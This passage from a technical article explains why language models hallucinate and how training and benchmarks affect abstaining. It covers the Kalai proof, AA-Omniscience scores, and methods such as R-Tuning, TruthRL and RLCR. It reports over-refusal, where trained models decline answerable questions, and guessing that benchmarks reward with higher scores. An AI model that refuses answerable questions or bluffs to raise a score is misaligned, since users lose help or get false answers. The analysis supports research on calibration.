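The answer's probability and the subject's popularity detected associated errors no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. They found that methods based on repeated sampling also detect these errors poorly.

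This result follows partly from the definition, because the team counted errors as associated if they depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do. But these errors also resembled correct answers in other ways, such as how sensitive the model was to changes in the vectors at the name and at the last token.

Associated errors were also the minority, at 16% of the Llama model's wrong answers. On questions about the most popular subjects, the model answered 52% correctly, made associated errors on 14%, and made other errors, which are more detectable, on 34%. For the least popular subjects, associated errors made up only 1% of all answers.

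### Signals that don't change the answer

A signal that a probe can detect may have no effect on what the model writes. The Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. They abstained twice and expressed doubt once, although a classifier could identify the famous names almost perfectly.

The same can happen with the answer itself. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, and the second was often more than 90% accurate. The same vectors contained both kinds of information, and where they disagreed, the model's answer matched the second. This resembles the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found when models had to produce their own answers.

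Post-training probably explains why familiarity affects behaviour in some models and not in others. Google trained the Gemma 2 assistant partly on examples that encourage abstaining, and Anthropic trained Claude not to guess when it lacks information. Changing the familiarity signal changed how often both models abstained. When such training ties abstaining to whether a name is familiar, it does little to stop a model from giving a wrong paper title for a familiar name like Karpathy.

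## Why models guess, and how often current ones do

Many models answer questions even when their internal vectors indicate that they lack the fact. To explain this, Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They also argue that post-training leaves many of these errors in place because most tests of language models reward guessing.

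### Judging answers and producing them

The proof links the task of generating valid text to the task of judging whether a given text is valid. In the judging task, half of the texts are valid and come from the same source as the training data. The other half are random picks from all plausible errors. A language model can act as the judge because it gives every text a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the model accepts a text when its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

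err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_judge is the share of texts it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and how often those texts really occur.

The bound comes from adding up two kinds of misjudgement. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all possible errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Now suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of real text. If δ is small, about a tenth of the model's output must also be text it would reject. Valid texts can account for only a little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The bound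 includes a factor of 2 because valid texts and errors each make up half of the judging task.

A birthday that never appears in the training text is the extreme case. There are 364 wrong dates, and a well-trained model gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misjudges half of the texts in the judging task, so the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

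Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the texts above the threshold had too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss that training minimizes. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

### Facts that appear once

The error rate for a whole class of facts depends on how often a question concerns a fact that was missing from the training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a fact makes up a share μ of all statements about birthdays. The chance that it appears exactly once among N training statements is N·μ·(1 − μ)^(N−1), so it adds μ·(1 − μ)^(N−1) to the expected singleton rate. This is almost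 the same as μ·(1 − μ)^N, the chance that the fact is missing from all N statements and then comes up in the next one. Adding this up over all facts shows that the singleton rate approximates the share of future questions about unseen facts.

Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 · ln N) / √N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If 20% of birthday statements are the only ones about that person's birthday, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The third term is small only for large datasets. With 100 million statements and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With a million it is under 8%, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing.

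The errors in this proof concern facts the model never saw, and a model with a perfect memory would still recall the singletons. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most the singleton rate plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. Real models have limited storage and also forget facts they saw, so their error rate should be higher.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, which can be much lower than the share of people who are mentioned only once. In the earlier Zipf's law example, about a third of the million entities get a single mention, but these make up only 2.3% of the 14.4 million mentions. The bound also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text states it. If they ask about obscure people more often than that, the model will make more errors.

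The proof also assumes that answers are random, so nothing else about a person helps to predict their birthday. Real facts often follow patterns, which lowers the error rate. A model that has never read where Pietro Mennea was born can still rule out most towns outside Italy. The proof further assumes that the training text contains no mistakes and states each fact in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these last two assumptions fail.

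Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or the option to abstain, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). As *Innovation* (2026) points out, that framework has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it could appear in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. A model also counts as hallucinating if it gives such statements any probability above zero. The 2025 version avoids the first problem because its set of errors can be all plausible falsehoods, and it also gives an error rate.

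Miao and Kearns say in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) that, with realistic amounts of data, the singleton rate and miscalibration essentially determine how much a model hallucinates. Perfect calibration can be a disadvantage because it may force the model to give some probability to statements it has never seen, many of them false.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never makes an error, but its δ is large because it abstains far more often than the people who wrote the training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training.

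A model with a large δ can also be well calibrated in the usual sense, because δ compares the model's output with the training text, not its confidence with its accuracy. A well-calibrated model can still abstain whenever its confidence is low.

### When a guess pays

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, something else must explain why many finished models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers and researchers score models. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right can expect a score of

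p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero only if p is greater than t. A penalty of one point thus makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of three points above 75%, and a penalty of nine points above 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of two points for 75%, but that corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Without a penalty for wrong answers, t is zero and any guess with a chance of being right is better than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. With a penalty of one point, the same guess loses 0.99 points on average. If two models know the same facts but only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses will score higher on any test that counts only correct answers.

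Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, asks a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead to lower ratings for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with some invented details.

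This part of the paper is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. Developers compete on these benchmarks, but they can also train models on private tests with other scoring rules. The count shows that public rankings reward guessing, but not how much they contribute to any particular model's guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. They argue that new hallucination tests will not be enough while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. The threshold should be stated because it determines the right behaviour: a model that is 60% sure should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 75%. If the instructions omit it, a model that abstains often will score better under some penalties and one that guesses often will score better under others, even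 if both judge their own confidence equally well. Researchers could also vary the threshold and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

Some tests of factual knowledge already took abstaining into account. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, reports the share of correct answers among the questions a model attempts, as well as an F-score that combines this share with overall accuracy. For a test with n questions, of which a model attempts m and gets c right, the F-score is the harmonic mean of c/n and c/m:

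F = 2c / (n + m)

Attempting one more question adds 1 to m and, on average, p to c, so it raises the F-score if p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains, on average, from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. The F-score therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are probably wrong, especially from models that know little.

### Six thousand questions and the option to decline

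Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that explicitly penalizes wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. One asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place.

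Models answer without search or documents. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting they don't know is better than answering incorrectly. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives each answer one of four grades. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that expresses uncertainty without giving a value counts as not attempted.

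If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. But the instructions don't state the size of the penalty, so the benchmark doesn't fully follow Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Without that information, a model with 40% confidence can't work out that it should abstain.

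Two hypothetical models illustrate what the measures capture. Both can answer the same 400 of 1,000 questions without guessing, and their guesses are right one time in ten. The cautious model guesses on 60 of the other 600 questions, and the bold one guesses on all of them.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 406 | 460 |
| Incorrect | 54 | 540 |
| Not attempted | 540 | 0 |
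| Accuracy | 40.6% | 46.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 9% | 100% |
| Index | 35.2 | −8.0 |

The models have the same knowledge, but their hallucination rates differ by a factor of 11. The one that guesses more readily would seem to have more knowledge if we measured only accuracy.

The three measures are also linked. Writing accuracy as A and the hallucination rate as H, both as fractions, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is H · (1 − A), so

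index = 100 · [A − H · (1 − A)]

Any two of the measures therefore determine the third.

The benchmark has some weaknesses. All the questions are in English, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-5 write them might favour related models. They also chose difficult questions, so the results overstate how often models are wrong in ordinary use. Some of the grading is strict, so an incomplete answer can count as a hallucination. For example, the grader's instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect if the right software version is "1.5.0".

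### Ten months on the same questions

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had an index above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. By September 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its "high" reasoning setting. All results in the following table are from version 1.0 of the benchmark.

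| Model | Date of results | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 90% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
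| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42 |

The shares of wrong answers, GPT-5's index, and the hallucination rates of the two Gemini 3 models were calculated with the formula above. The other figures come from Artificial Analysis, including the 48% for Claude, which is from its announcement of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

GPT-6 Astra scores about 40 points higher on the index than the leader of November 2025, but its hallucination rate is almost the same. The improvement came almost entirely from answering more questions correctly, which also reduced the total number of wrong answers. When GPT-6 Astra can't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one about half the time. OpenAI's own models did become more cautious, since GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%.

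Google's models show how much guessing can fall while accuracy stays nearly the same. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 55.9% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 55.25%. Out of 6,000 questions, the newer model answered 39 fewer correctly but about 1,060 fewer incorrectly. If both models store the same facts, nearly all the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld would have been wrong, and it must have had a fairly good signal of which ones to withhold. But the newer model might store more facts, in which case its additional correct answers could hide the loss of others that it withheld.

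Gemini 4 Argon is more cautious still. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its accuracy is 50%, five points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its hallucination rate was the lowest of any model with a comparable overall score. It gave about three fewer wrong answers than 3.1 Pro for every correct answer lost, compared with 27 fewer for the step from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. If the models' knowledge is similar, avoiding wrong answers now means losing more correct ones, as one would expect, because a model that abstains more often has to withhold answers that are increasingly likely to be right.

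Argon and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same index for different reasons. Argon rarely gives a wrong answer, while GPT-6 Astra gets more questions right, through knowledge or guessing, but is wrong more than twice as often.

### Version 1.1 and a reported rate of 4.2%

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the benchmark with version 1.1 on 27 October 2026. It removed questions that it had published or that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or incorrect ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, all private (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Index scores were on average 2 points lower than in version 1.0, with a median difference of 0.6. These were the results of four leading models at the start of November 2026.

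| Model, version 1.1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |

The accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 can be calculated from the other figures. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 50%, about the same as on the old version.

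Argon's rate, however, dropped from 15% to 4%, and Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why. The revised questions may be part of the reason. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to hallucinate, and these false errors make up a larger share of the total for a model that makes few errors. Because of shifts like this, scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even when the average difference is small.

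In mid-November, the news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported an even lower rate for Carbon, citing a 7 November update to the benchmark. This doesn't match Artificial Analysis' own figures. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, puts Carbon's rate at 11% and Argon's at 4%, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had the same figures at the start of November. Voss probably confused the two models, since 4.2% rounds to Argon's 4%. A later re-test of Carbon could also explain the number, but the article gives no details of one beyond mentioning the update.

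The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so even if the 4.2% figure were correct, it would not mean that 4.2% of the model's answers are wrong. Carbon fails to answer 42% of the questions correctly, and it gives wrong answers to 11% of those, or 4.6% of all questions. Ignoring partially correct answers, it attempts roughly 63% of the questions, so about 7% of its answers are wrong.

Carbon is less cautious than Argon but has a better index, because its accuracy is ten points higher and its share of wrong answers is only about 2.5 points higher. Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same index, but Fable 5.1 is right on 68% of the questions and wrong on 22%, while Argon is right on 48% and wrong on 2%. Their scores would differ if the penalty for a wrong answer were not one point.

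| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Fable 5.1 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 47 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 42 |

Someone who can easily check the answers might therefore prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who can't might prefer Argon. The table applies different penalties to the same answers. If the instructions had stated a penalty of three points, Fable 5.1 might have abstained more often and scored better than 2.

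### A billion parameters and a rate of 1%

On the version 1.0 leaderboard in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, far below GPT-6 Astra's. It has only about a billion parameters, and models of that size can store few of the facts needed for such a difficult test. In March 2026, four other models with 1 to 1.2 billion parameters had accuracies between 4% and 7%, according to Artificial Analysis.

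If MiniCPM5-1B is similar, it abstains on more than nine questions out of ten. This makes the few answers it gives reliable, but a low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much or can tell which facts it lacks. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% without distinguishing known facts from unknown ones.

The index has a milder version of the same problem. A model with an accuracy of 4–7% and a hallucination rate of 1% would score between 3 and 6, about the same as the best model of November 2025. Jackson and colleagues noted that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. A score of 0 no longer ranks near the top, now that the best models score around 50. Jackson and colleagues also suggested that a future version could subtract only half a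 point for a wrong answer, which would lower the confidence needed to justify answering from 50% to a third.

Small models can also be cautious. In the original tests, models with more parameters were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had more than twice the accuracy and three times the hallucination rate. A good assessment therefore needs both measures.

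Artificial Analysis now includes both in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. In the version released in October 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the total and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, another 5%. This changes when a guess pays. If a model has accuracy A and hallucination rate H, one more answer with a probability p of being right raises its total only if

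p > 1 / (3 − 2A − H)

The threshold is 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For Claude Opus 5.5, it is about 84%, even though accuracy has twice the weight of the hallucination rate. Opus 5.5's threshold is higher because there are fewer questions it doesn't answer correctly, so each additional wrong answer raises its hallucination rate more. A developer who wanted to raise Opus 5.5's ranking would have a clear reason to make it abstain more often on these questions.

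Most of the ranking still comes from tests that reward only success. One of them, HLE-Diamond, is a revised selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam and contributes another 10%. For a separate ranking of models that make decisions about documents and tools, Artificial Analysis uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and adds an option to decline.

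## Training models to abstain

Public rankings may reward guessing, but developers can choose post-training examples and rewards that favour abstaining. It is easy to make a model abstain more often, but much harder to make it abstain only on questions it would get wrong. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines questions it could have answered.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

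In supervised training, a model learns to imitate example answers. To teach it to abstain, some of the examples have to be "I don't know", so developers first need to find out which questions the model can't answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of R-Tuning, an established method for this. They sampled 256 answers from the model to each training question. If any was correct, they used the reference answer as the example, and if all were wrong, they used "I don't know". They then trained the model on all these examples.

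One correct answer in 256 attempts is a low bar for calling a question known. A model guessing at random among 100 towns would have a 92% chance of naming the right one at least once in 256 attempts. A stricter cut-off would exclude most lucky guesses, but it would also label as unknown some facts that the model can recall only occasionally.

The training labels have to match what the particular model has stored. Suppose one model has stored Pietro Mennea's birthplace and another has not. Training on the answer "Barletta" teaches the first model to state a fact it has, but it may teach the second a general habit of naming a plausible town, because that model has nothing to base the answer on. Training on "I don't know" would suit the second model but teach the first to withhold a fact it has.

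Wei and colleagues trained models on the reference answer to every question, whether or not the models already knew it, and saw the damage from mismatched examples. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval on CRAG, the set of factual questions that also supplied the training data. The last two rows show results from reinforcement learning.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
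|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Reference answers to all questions | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

After training on all the reference answers, the model never abstained, and it gave far more wrong answers and fewer correct ones than the original model. R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by only 5 points compared with the original model, while correct answers fell by 14. Over-refusal can't be the main cause of that fall, because most of it also occurred in the model trained on all the reference answers, without any "I don't know" examples. Compared with that model, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by 32 points and correct ones by 3.

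The method did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83% of them, but after R-Tuning on CRAG it declined 91% and solved 2%. Over-refusal may explain only part of this drop, because the model trained on all the reference answers also solved only 16%. R-Tuning may have damaged the model's mathematics in the same way. If it did, many of the refusals were justified, because the model could no longer solve those problems.

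### Three-way rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As with AA-Omniscience's index, answering pays when the probability p of being right is above 50%. If abstaining earns r points instead of zero, answering pays when

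p > (1 + r) / 2

The algorithm has the model answer each question several times and compares each reward with the group's average, so it works without an estimate of p. Suppose the model gives three wrong answers and abstains once. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, which average −0.75. Abstaining is 0.75 above the average, so it becomes more likely. If the model instead gives three correct answers and abstains once, the average is 0.75 and abstaining becomes less likely. Each group shows whether the model can currently answer the question, without a separate labelling step.

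If abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer, all four rewards in the first group would be −1 and the model would learn nothing from that group. When Wei and colleagues tested this two-way reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether. They also tried adding fixed labels from the 256 sampled answers to the three-way reward. With retrieved documents, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones then fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suggest that the labels became outdated as training changed what the model could answer.

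The three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG by 28 points and its correct answers by 1.4. Qwen2.5 7B lost more correct answers, falling from 31% to 25%, while its wrong answers fell from 48% to 9%. These losses are larger when measured against the two-way reward, which raised correct answers to 43% for Llama and 35% for Qwen. But this comparison exaggerates them, because some of the extra correct answers are probably lucky guesses.

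Changing the reward for abstaining had roughly the effect that the formula predicts. These results are for Llama with retrieved documents.

| Points for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Between the last two rows, the model withheld about ten more answers per 100 questions and gave six fewer correct ones. If the two trained models otherwise know the same facts, about 63% of the extra withheld answers would have been right, within the expected 50–75%. Between the first two rows, only about 13% would have been right, below the expected 25–50%. The model therefore responds to the incentive, though not exactly as an ideal guesser would.

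Training on CRAG also reduced wrong answers on other sets of factual questions. On Natural Questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 49% to 31%, while its correct answers hardly fell. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, its wrong answers fell from 65% to 16% and its correct ones from 10.5% to 8.2%. Qwen lost more than half of its few correct answers on MuSiQue. On GSM8K, the model trained with the three-way reward declined to answer only 3% of the problems and solved slightly more than before.

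### Rewards for stated confidence

Another approach has the model give its best answer every time and say how confident it is. Software can then withhold answers below any chosen threshold, and users can change the threshold without retraining the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR. The reward for an answer with stated confidence q is

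R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. A wrong answer costs nothing at 0% confidence and a full point at 100%.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a probability of q, the average reward is p − p·(1 − q)² − (1 − p)·q². This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. For example, if the model's information makes Barletta 60% likely to be Mennea's birthplace and Bari 30%, it does best to answer Barletta and state 60%.

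| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Barletta | 60% | 0.36 |
| Barletta | 90% | 0.27 |
| Barletta | 100% | 0.20 |
| Bari | 30% | 0.09 |
| Something certain to be wrong | 0% | 0 |

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, "Barletta" at 60% would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would score 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would also encourage honest confidence, but a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. In this example, it would lower the average reward for "Barletta" to −0.07, so the model would again do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

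Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to read. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model therefore learned to state its confidence mainly on questions about documents. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test whether this ability carries over to knowledge stored in the model's weights. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

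| Training | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA error | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 58% | 37 | 13.5% | 81 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 62% | 38 | 12.4% | 88 |
| RLCR | 61% | 6 | 12.1% | 34 |

On TriviaQA, the RLCR model's confidence became accurate on average and also distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73. On SimpleQA's obscure questions, which were much harder, the AUROC was 0.60 and the average Brier penalty was 0.24. Assigning 12% confidence to every answer would have given a penalty of only 0.11. The model was far less overconfident than before, but it was still much too confident about the facts it was least likely to know.

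Results also depend on the training questions. Training the model on mathematics gave it a calibration error of 54 points on SimpleQA, instead of 34. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than the reward did. A model trained only for correct answers still had an error of 34 points on HotpotQA when it reasoned this way, compared with 9 for an RLCR model that skipped the reasoning and 3 for one that included it. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

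### Comparison with a simple filter

Retraining a whole model is worthwhile only if it beats methods that need less computation. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They used a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule, in which, for a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong answer loses t, and abstaining earns nothing. The instructions stated the threshold each time.

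The cheap method is a filter. The original model writes an answer, and software then asks it whether that answer is true. The difference z between the model's scores for "True" and "False" gives the estimated probability

p̂ = σ(α·z + β)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The team fitted α and β to the results on 500 questions. Software shows the answer only if p̂ is above t. A more elaborate method, the selector, uses the same model with an added adapter, which the team trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer is correct.

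For comparison, the team trained four variants of the model with reinforcement learning, three times each, on 504 questions at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. It then tested everything at 65% and 85%, thresholds not used in training. The table gives points per 100 questions, averaged over these two thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among answers | TriviaQA points | Natural Questions points |
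|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −14.12 | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 28% | 22% | 0.91 | −2.25 |
| Filter | 20% | 23% | 2.42 | −3.08 |
| Selector | 31% | 15% | 4.25 | −1.20 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but none of its variants matched the filter's average score on TriviaQA. The differences between the variants were too inconsistent across training runs to show which design was best. The selector clearly beat the filter, answering more questions with fewer errors. It also took less time to train than a reinforcement learning run.

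The models trained with reinforcement learning barely responded to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions that the best variant answered fell by only 2 percentage points, about the same drop as for a variant whose training reward ignored the threshold. The selector's share fell from 41% to 21%. The filter's fell from 40% to almost zero, because only two of the 2,000 answers had an estimated probability above 85%.

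The training algorithm may be one reason. It scores each attempt at a question by subtracting the average reward for the group of attempts at that question. If the model answers in every attempt, the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels its effect. The model can therefore learn the effect of the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues trained on few questions and say that their results don't rule out success with other training set-ups. TruthRL used different data, graders and settings, and its starting model already abstained on 15% of CRAG questions.

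On Natural Questions, every method did worse than abstaining on everything. The team had fitted the filter and trained the selector only on TriviaQA, and a threshold that suits one set of questions may not suit another. Strict grading also lowered the scores. A person reviewed 75 of the responses, with suggestions from ChatGPT, and found 19 correct ones that the software had marked wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's score from −1.20 to −0.40, close enough to zero that its true value could be positive.

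### When abstaining doesn't carry over

Training can also teach a model how often to abstain without teaching it which questions to abstain on. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on questions about particular periods, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the correct response is "No Answer". Each question came with an article, so the task tests whether a model can detect that the article gives no valid answer, rather than whether it can detect gaps in its own memory.

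In reinforcement learning, a correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, a correct answer earned up to 2, and any other response earned nothing. Suppose a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable, and these make up a share u of the training set. Always abstaining earns u points per question. Always answering earns 2a·(1 − u), where a is the fraction of the available points that the model gets on answerable questions. At the original share of 12.4%, always answering scores higher if a is above 7%. If half of the questions are unanswerable, it scores higher only if a is above 50%. The trained models behaved much as this calculation predicts. With the original data, the model rarely abstained. When the share was raised to 50%, it abstained on every question.

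The team then tested the models on SQuAD, whose questions also come with a passage. For 1,531 of the test questions, the passage didn't contain the answer.

| Model and training | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, original | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5 billion, supervised | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5 billion, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| 7 billion, original | 193 | 19 |
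| 7 billion, supervised | 1,062 | 330 |

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated abstaining in the small model and also made abstaining rarer on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Supervised training transferred better in the larger model, which identified over five times as many unanswerable questions as before but also made 311 more needless refusals.

TruthRL's much better transfer may be due to its reward, which depends on what the model can currently answer. Zhou and colleagues' reward depends on fixed labels, so a model that can't identify the unanswerable questions does best by always answering or always abstaining, whichever earns more reward on average. The two studies also differ in model size and question type, so the reward may not be the only reason.

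### K2-Horizon's abstention data

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a full set of training data for teaching models to abstain. A language model writes six questions and answers about each passage from a public source. Filters remove questions that are malformed, give away the answer or refer to "the passage", and a further step checks that the passage supports the answer.

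Another review then changes the answer to "[IDK]" ("I don't know") for questions whose answers depend on a particular source or an unstated date, such as the calories in a product or a current statistic. Questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. Unlike in R-Tuning, the labels depend on the question and are the same for every model, so a question about an obscure founding year keeps its answer even if the model has never stored that year.

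K2-Horizon's developers then sampled four responses to each question and kept the correct answers and the abstentions. If all four responses were wrong, they dropped the question, whereas R-Tuning would turn it into an example of abstaining. The developers generated their supervised data mainly with other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. If these models also wrote the abstention examples, the examples reflect those models' knowledge rather than K2-Horizon's.

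The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, also went through reinforcement learning on such questions. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining 0.25 and a wrong answer nothing. On a question labelled "[IDK]", abstaining earned 1 point and any answer nothing. If the model puts the chance of an "[IDK]" label at u, it should answer only when

p > 0.25 + u / (1 − u)

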